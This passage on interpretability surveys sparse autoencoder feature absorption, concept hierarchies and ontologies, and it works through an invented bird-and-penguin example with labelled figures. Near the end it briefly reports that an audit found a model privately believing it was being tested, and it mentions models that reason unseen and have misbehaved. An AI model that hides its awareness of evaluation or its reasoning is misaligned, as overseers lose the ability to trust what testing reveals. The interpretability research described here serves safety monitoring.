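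In the Tree SAE, a latent can be active only if its parent is, and each level, together with the levels above it, has to reconstruct the representation. Training also moves unused latents to parents whose inputs are frequent or poorly reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE had about as little absorption and splitting as a Matryoshka SAE and reconstructed the representations better. It also had more parent-child pairs that met both requirements. Latents with the same parent were active together less than 3 per cent of the time, so they mostly covered different cases. Many latents still go unused because the structure is rigid, and some parent-child pairs fail the second requirement.

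| Design | Levels | Which latent is whose parent | Can a child be active without its parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | five nested sizes, chosen in advance | not specified | yes |
| Hierarchical | two | fixed groups of 16 or 64 | no |
| Tree | two or four, sizes chosen in advance | training decides, one parent each | no |

The last column matters for learning about the model because the hierarchical and Tree designs force a "penguin" latent placed under "bird" to be active only when "bird" is. In such a dictionary, a "bird" latent that is active on penguins is therefore no evidence that the model treats penguins as birds. In all three designs, researchers also have to choose the number of levels beforehand. A tree can place "knife" under either "weapon" or "kitchen utensil", but not both, unless the dictionary has two latents for it.

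Forcing the parent to be active doesn't completely remove absorption, because the parent can still be active very weakly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call this the soft form of absorption, in which the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. They measure it by correlating the parent's activity with that of its most active child, and they measure the hard form by how often the parent is active at all when a child is. In tests of current designs on visual data, both forms made the hierarchies worse.

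### Silent latents and stored facts

When a general latent fails to activate on some members of its category, the pattern resembles one explanation of human memory. Murphy and colleagues thought that people who have stored "dogs breathe" can answer from that fact without using a general category. Similarly, a "penguin" latent that includes the bird direction makes the "bird" latent unnecessary for penguins. This similarity may suggest that the network, like a person, stores answers for familiar cases and uses the category for the rest, but it doesn't establish that.

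The experiment with four invented directions shows that this conclusion does not follow. Its data were sums of random vectors, with no facts to store and no inference to skip, but the general latent still developed a hole because the sparsity penalty alone produces one. The language model could also spell "short" before anyone had trained an SAE on it.

The savings also differ in kind, since a stored fact saves a person time, while absorption only reduces activity in the SAE. In a sense, the sparsity penalty works against cognitive economy. If an SAE has 20 latents for kinds of bird, copying the bird direction into each of them doesn't increase the penalty, but using two latents at once does, so training favors 20 copies over one shared entry.

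### Is the gap in the model?

A language model might represent penguins without using the feature it uses for other birds. In that case, a "bird" latent in an SAE that doesn't activate on penguins would accurately reflect the model. Distinguishing this from absorption requires evidence beyond the examples that activate the latent, and some of that evidence is easy to get.

The quickest check is to look at the latent's score before the SAE decides which latents to keep. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that in Top-K SAEs, general latents usually had positive scores on the inputs they missed, but too many other latents scored higher, so the selection rule discarded general information that was present.

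Another option is to change the dictionary while keeping the model fixed. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model that had learned from children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the name Lily. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent wasn't active on "Lily", which now had a latent of its own. The model was the same both times, so the hole can't have been in the model. Finding a hole in every SAE is weaker evidence that the model has one, because the hole might still come from the sparsity the SAEs share. It can also be hard to find the same latent twice. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another run or at another level of sparsity.

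The autoencoder's weights can also help distinguish absorption from a real gap in the model's representation. Absorption gives the encoder of the "bird" latent a negative penguin component and the decoder of the "penguin" latent a bird component. Neither would appear if the model left the bird direction out of its representation of penguins. That representation would then be just $r$, so a "bird" latent with the encoder $v$ would already be inactive on penguins, since $v \cdot r = 0$, and the "penguin" latent would not need $v$ in its decoder. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch between encoder and decoder to detect absorption, but caution that the two can differ for other reasons.

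A probe can test the representations directly, provided that its training examples include no penguins. A probe trained on penguins could learn to accept anything with either the bird direction or the penguin direction, so it would classify penguins as birds even if their representations lacked the bird direction. If a probe trained without penguins still accepts them, their representations probably contain the bird direction and the SAE failed to detect it.

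The strongest evidence would come from changing the model's own representations. An experimenter could remove the bird direction from "robin" and "penguin" and ask about feathers and wings each time, with random directions of the same length as a control. If the model had answered correctly for both birds before the change, and its answers then got worse only for robins, it must get the penguin's properties some other way, and the gap would reflect how the model represents penguins. If the answers got worse for both, the gap would be an error in the dictionary.

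Chanin and colleagues did something close to this for spelling and found that the gap was in the autoencoder's dictionary. The evidence for WordNet families is much weaker. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues added a family's direction to a representation in layer 6 of Pythia 160M, the model's relative score for the right category name typically rose by 0.052. Adding a member's direction raised it by the same amount, and removing the family's direction lowered it by only 0.009. So these directions can affect the answer, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the general direction from that of the specific ones, or show whether the model depends on the general one when it reads ordinary text.

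## Describing a network's concepts as an ontology: the case of "bird" and "penguin"

A "bird" latent that isn't active on penguins is a problem for anyone studying that latent, and a bigger problem for anyone cataloguing the whole dictionary. An ontology is an explicit list of concepts and the relations among them. Researchers could use an ontology of a language model's concepts to name a new latent by its place among latents that already have names, to notice gaps, such as a "bird" latent with robins and eagles below it but no penguins, and to choose what to monitor or steer. For example, someone who wants to catch every text about birds needs to know whether the "bird" latent is enough or whether to add several more specific ones.

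### Lists, trees, graphs and spaces

The simplest ontology, which barely counts as one, is a flat list of latents with a description of each. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, object that such a list mixes a subject's concepts with latents for punctuation and formatting, and that it scatters related ideas over many entries without showing how they are related. A single sentence can activate thousands of latents, so reading the entries one by one doesn't help much.

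A tree adds links but gives each concept only one parent, while a directed graph without loops allows several.

In a graded similarity space, concepts have positions rather than links to one another. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built such a space from 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, using ten pairs of opposites to find a direction for each scale. They compared the positions of 360 words in Llama models with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to over 0.8, depending on the scale. Moving a word along one direction also changed the model's ratings on other scales, and the change was larger when the two directions had a higher cosine. They take this as a reason not to treat features as a catalogue of separate items.

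A space of this kind handles degrees well, but cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't represent that penguins are a kind of bird and not the reverse.

### How researchers draw the links

Grandien and colleagues built a graph of features from their activity alone. They ran SAEs on 500,000 captioned images and linked a child feature to a parent when the parent was active in about 90 per cent of the cases where the child was, counting strong activity more heavily. They then removed any direct link that a longer path already covered. To check the links, they tested whether the images that activated a child were more alike than those that activated its parent, and whether siblings resembled each other.

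With a standard SAE, the graph included about a third of the latents and mostly had two levels. A variant of the Matryoshka SAE, which nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes, gave a deeper graph. Some of its groupings were sensible, such as chickens under birds, with roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. Eggs can go under chickens because the links cover any narrowing of a topic, not only "is a kind of". The graph also put angels under birds, presumably because they have wings. Muchane and colleagues' design, which fixes the groups in advance, did worst on meaning in these tests, and its children were often more abstract than their parents.

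Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a looser rule on text. For each latent in SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, they looked for a parent, which they defined as the least frequent other latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens where the first, the child, was active. When the parent was fairly specific, 70 per cent of the pairs passed a test for being a category and a member of it, such as news media and Reuters. But 87 per cent of the children had only a very broad parent.

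They also tried the reverse, starting from a hierarchy that people had defined. Tokens beginning with "st" are a subset of those beginning with "s", and there were 58,104 such pairs to check across the SAEs. The matching latents kept the nesting in only 0.8 per cent of pairs. In 39 per cent, the two groups shared one latent. "Tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t", apparently because the latents respond to a letter anywhere near the start. An SAE can therefore contain many sensible links and still reproduce very little of a hierarchy defined by people.

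Winnicki and colleagues draw two kinds of links between latents, one subject at a time. They took latents from two neighbouring layers of a Gemma model and kept those characteristic of a biology textbook, using textbooks on world history and geology for contrast. Their first graph joins latents that occur in the same sentences or chapters. The second uses another sparse network, trained to map one layer to the next, to estimate which latents in the first layer support which latents in the second. An automated step then labels links based on the sentences behind them, so a link isn't assumed to mean "is a". The resulting layout recovered much of the book's division into chapters, but this is weaker support than it sounds because chapter statistics had also helped to select the latents.

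### Exceptions and the Nixon diamond

None of these graphs has a place for the fact that birds fly and penguins don't. Knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with writing facts in a form programs can reason with, has dealt with such cases since the 1970s. Schatz mentions that one could keep the tree by splitting birds into flying and non-flying ones. This works for a single property, but flying, singing and migrating vary more or less separately, so a tree that split birds by all three would need up to eight categories.

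The alternative is to keep "flies" as a default, as in Collins and Quillian's network, where the search stops at the first answer it reaches. But a redundant link can break this method. Suppose Pip is a penguin. The path from Pip through "penguin" to "doesn't fly" has two links, and the path through "penguin" and "bird" to "flies" has three, so the search reaches the right answer first. If we add a direct link from Pip to "bird", which is true but already implied, "flies" is also two links away, and counting links no longer favors the right answer.

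David Touretzky solved this problem in a 1986 book, *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems*, with a different measure he called inferential distance. "Penguin" counts as nearer to Pip than "bird" does if there is a path from Pip through "penguin" to "bird". The extra link doesn't remove that path, so Pip still doesn't fly. This matters for graphs drawn from activity because they tend to contain many such shortcuts. A latent for animals may be active on every penguin text, in which case the rule links the penguin and animal latents directly.

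Some conflicts have no nearer category. By default Quakers are pacifists and Republicans aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. This is the Nixon diamond, named after the shape of the diagram:

$$\text{Nixon} \to \text{Quaker} \to \text{pacifist}, \qquad \text{Nixon} \to \text{Republican} \not\to \text{pacifist}$$

No path leads from "Quaker" to "Republican" or back, so inferential distance doesn't rank them. Touretzky's system allows two internally consistent sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. In 1987 Touretzky, John Horty and Richmond Thomason published a sceptical version that draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

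A bare tree can't represent this conflict because it has to put Nixon under one parent, which gives a definite answer. A similarity space might place Nixon halfway along a pacifist–militarist scale, but it might also place someone there about whom the model has no information. A graph with several parents and defaults distinguishes conflicting information from missing information.

### WordNet's editors and the model

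WordNet, the usual benchmark for such hierarchies, records how lexicographers sorted the senses of English words. It isn't a strict tree, since it puts "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal". It also has a level between "penguin" and "bird" called "sphenisciform seabird", and a model with no latent for that level has missed very little. Schatz notes that a botanist's everyday categories for plants would be finer than most people's, so there is no single right set of levels even among people.

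A mismatch with WordNet can also be a correct description of the model. In one of Grandien and colleagues' graphs, swimming pools and billiard tables shared the parent "pool". CLIP, which learned from captions, encoded the images, and the shared word probably brought them together. WordNet separates these senses, so a score based on it would count the link as an error.

Agreement with WordNet is also limited evidence. Nonsense categories passed some of the same geometric checks as WordNet's animals, because the word lists themselves produced part of the pattern. WordNet also classes robins and penguins equally as birds and doesn't record which of them fly. It can be used to choose which links to look for, but evidence that a model has those links must come from the model itself.

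### Thirty-four missing penguins

In this invented example, a researcher has 1,000 texts about birds, 40 for each of 25 kinds, including penguins. A "bird" latent is active on 930 of the 960 texts about other birds, but on only 6 of the 40 about penguins. A "penguin" latent is active on 38 of the 40 penguin texts.

Penguins make up only 4 per cent of the texts but 34 of the 64 texts on which the "bird" latent is inactive. The latent still looks excellent overall, because it is active on 93.6 per cent of the texts.

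A strict inclusion test asks how often the "bird" latent is active when the "penguin" latent is. Only two penguin texts lack the "penguin" latent, so at least four of the six with an active "bird" latent must have both:

$$\frac{4}{38} \;\le\; P(\text{bird active} \mid \text{penguin active}) \;\le\; \frac{6}{38}$$

This is between 0.11 and 0.16, well below a threshold of 0.9, so penguins don't count as birds by this test. If an "animal" latent is active on all the penguin texts, the graph will put "penguin" directly under "animal", next to "bird". The usual scores don't measure this error, because they average over the links in the graph and this link is missing. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would restore it but also add many false links.

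A bird latent may fail to activate on "penguin" for at least three reasons. The dictionary may miss the bird feature in penguins because of feature absorption, even though the model represents it. The latent may respond more weakly to less typical birds. Or the model may not use its bird direction for penguins.

If a linear probe trained on the other 24 kinds of bird classifies most penguin texts as "bird", that suggests the dictionary is missing a feature. The probe's negative examples should include bats and fish, so that it can't succeed by detecting animals. Texts about seals make a good final check because they share ice, fish and swimming with texts about penguins. A probe that classifies both as "bird" has probably not found the concept. A probe that doesn't classify penguin texts as "bird" is harder to interpret, because it may have learned to detect flight and song.

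To test for typicality, the researcher can count how often the latent is active on each kind of bird. The same total of 930 could come from two very different patterns, again with invented figures:

| Texts with an active "bird" latent | Fades with typicality | Hole at penguins |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more typical kinds | 800 of 800 | 775 of 800 |
| chicken | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| turkey | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
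| emu | 29 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| ostrich | 28 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| penguin | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The rows for emus and ostriches are informative because these birds are also atypical but may have no latents of their own. Eagles would also help because they are fairly typical birds, but people write about them so much that the dictionary may well have an "eagle" latent. If the "bird" latent failed to fire on eagles, that would point to absorption. It would also help to plot the latent's score before selection, because a cut-off can make a gradual decline look abrupt. Both explanations could be partly true.

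To find out whether the model uses its bird direction for penguins, the researcher needs to intervene on that direction. The test should preferably use a nonsense property, because the model can't have learned separately that penguins have it. The researcher tells the model that all birds are daxable and asks whether robins, penguins and seals are. The researcher then removes the bird direction and asks again, and removes random directions as a control.

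If "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 for robins and from 0.85 to 0.50 for penguins, while intervening on random directions changes little, the gap is in the dictionary. If the figure for penguins stays at 0.85, the latent's silence on penguins was at least partly accurate. This can happen even when the probe classifies penguins as birds, since a model can hold information that it doesn't use for a given task. A "No" about penguins before any intervention would be weaker evidence, because people also hesitate to extend new properties to atypical members of a category, even when they fully accept them as members.

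### What to write down about a link

The example shows why a line between two names is too little. Direction has to come first. Suppose a "robin" latent is active on exactly the 40 robin texts, and the "bird" latent is active on all of those too. From robin to bird the share is 40 out of 40, but from bird to robin it is 40 out of 936, or 4 per cent. The measure that Winnicki and colleagues use for texts in common has no direction:

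$$J = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}} = \frac{40}{40 + 936 - 40} \approx 0.04$$

Here $C_{ab}$ is the number of texts on which both latents are active, and $C_{aa}$ and $C_{bb}$ are the numbers of texts on which each latent is active. A perfect case of inclusion scores close to zero. The measure suits its purpose of finding ideas that come up together, but it would be a mistake to read the graph as a taxonomy.

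A measure of strength needs to come with the counts used to calculate it. Six out of 40 texts is 15 per cent, but with so few texts the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 7 to 29 per cent.

Penguins are an exception to "birds fly", and this is a fact about birds. They are also an exception to "the 'bird' latent is active on birds", but this may be a fact only about the dictionary. A record that mixes these two kinds of exception is misleading.

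"Penguin" is also a publisher and part of the name of a hockey team, so the inclusion test can miss a real link between "penguin" and "bird". If the "penguin" latent is active on 38 texts about the bird and 60 about paperbacks and hockey, a flawless "bird" latent would be active on only 38 of those 98 texts, or 39 per cent, and the test would fail again.

The kind of evidence matters because different kinds can conflict. Co-activation can come from the SAE itself. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters with no parent-child relations, the positions of the clusters still produced a hierarchy. Geometry can also be misleading: in one of the Qwen models described earlier, directions that usually identified an organism's parent rarely changed the model's answer. Cao and colleagues combine co-activation with a geometric check, which removes many false parents, but neither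 part tests whether the model uses the link.

If the tests favour a hole in the dictionary, the record for this pair might look like this, with every figure invented:

| Entry | From "penguin" to "bird" |
|---|---|
| Direction | 4 to 6 of 38 upwards, 4 to 6 of 936 downwards |
| Strength | "bird" latent active on 15% of penguin texts (40 texts) |
| Exceptions in the dictionary | penguins only; emus and ostriches are normal |
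| Exceptions among properties | doesn't fly |
| Context | English texts about animals, one layer, one SAE |
| Co-activation | fails at a threshold of 0.9 |
| Geometry | probe trained without penguins accepts 37 of 40 |
| Intervention | removing the bird direction lowers "Yes" from 0.85 to 0.50 |

This record shows that anyone monitoring for birds should watch both latents, which together are active on at least 968 of the 1,000 texts.

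### Is a full catalogue worth making?

Each such record requires a probe, a set of graded examples and an intervention, and a large dictionary has tens of thousands of latents. Several leading researchers have concluded that a complete account of this kind is the wrong goal at present. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey argues that this work is urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because some have misbehaved in ways that call for an investigation. An investigator wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and few of the catalogue's entries would help answer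 that.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging methods by measurable tasks tied to safety goals, and cited a case in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it is better to study a network's own neurons than to start with a list of supposed features and try to extract them all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, give this some practical support. They selected neurons without training a dictionary, and these generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods.

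Researchers can also describe a network's concepts without fixing a list of them beforehand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a representation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the representation from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped to reveal that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested.

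These are good arguments against cataloguing everything, but the links still matter. A neuron for "bird" could miss penguins just as a latent can, and anyone building a monitor on it would need to run the same tests. A written description might mention a seabird, Antarctica and a zoo without establishing which of these the model later uses. A sensible catalogue would probably be closer in scale to Winnicki and colleagues' single textbook, or smaller, with careful records for the few dozen concepts that a particular monitor depends on.
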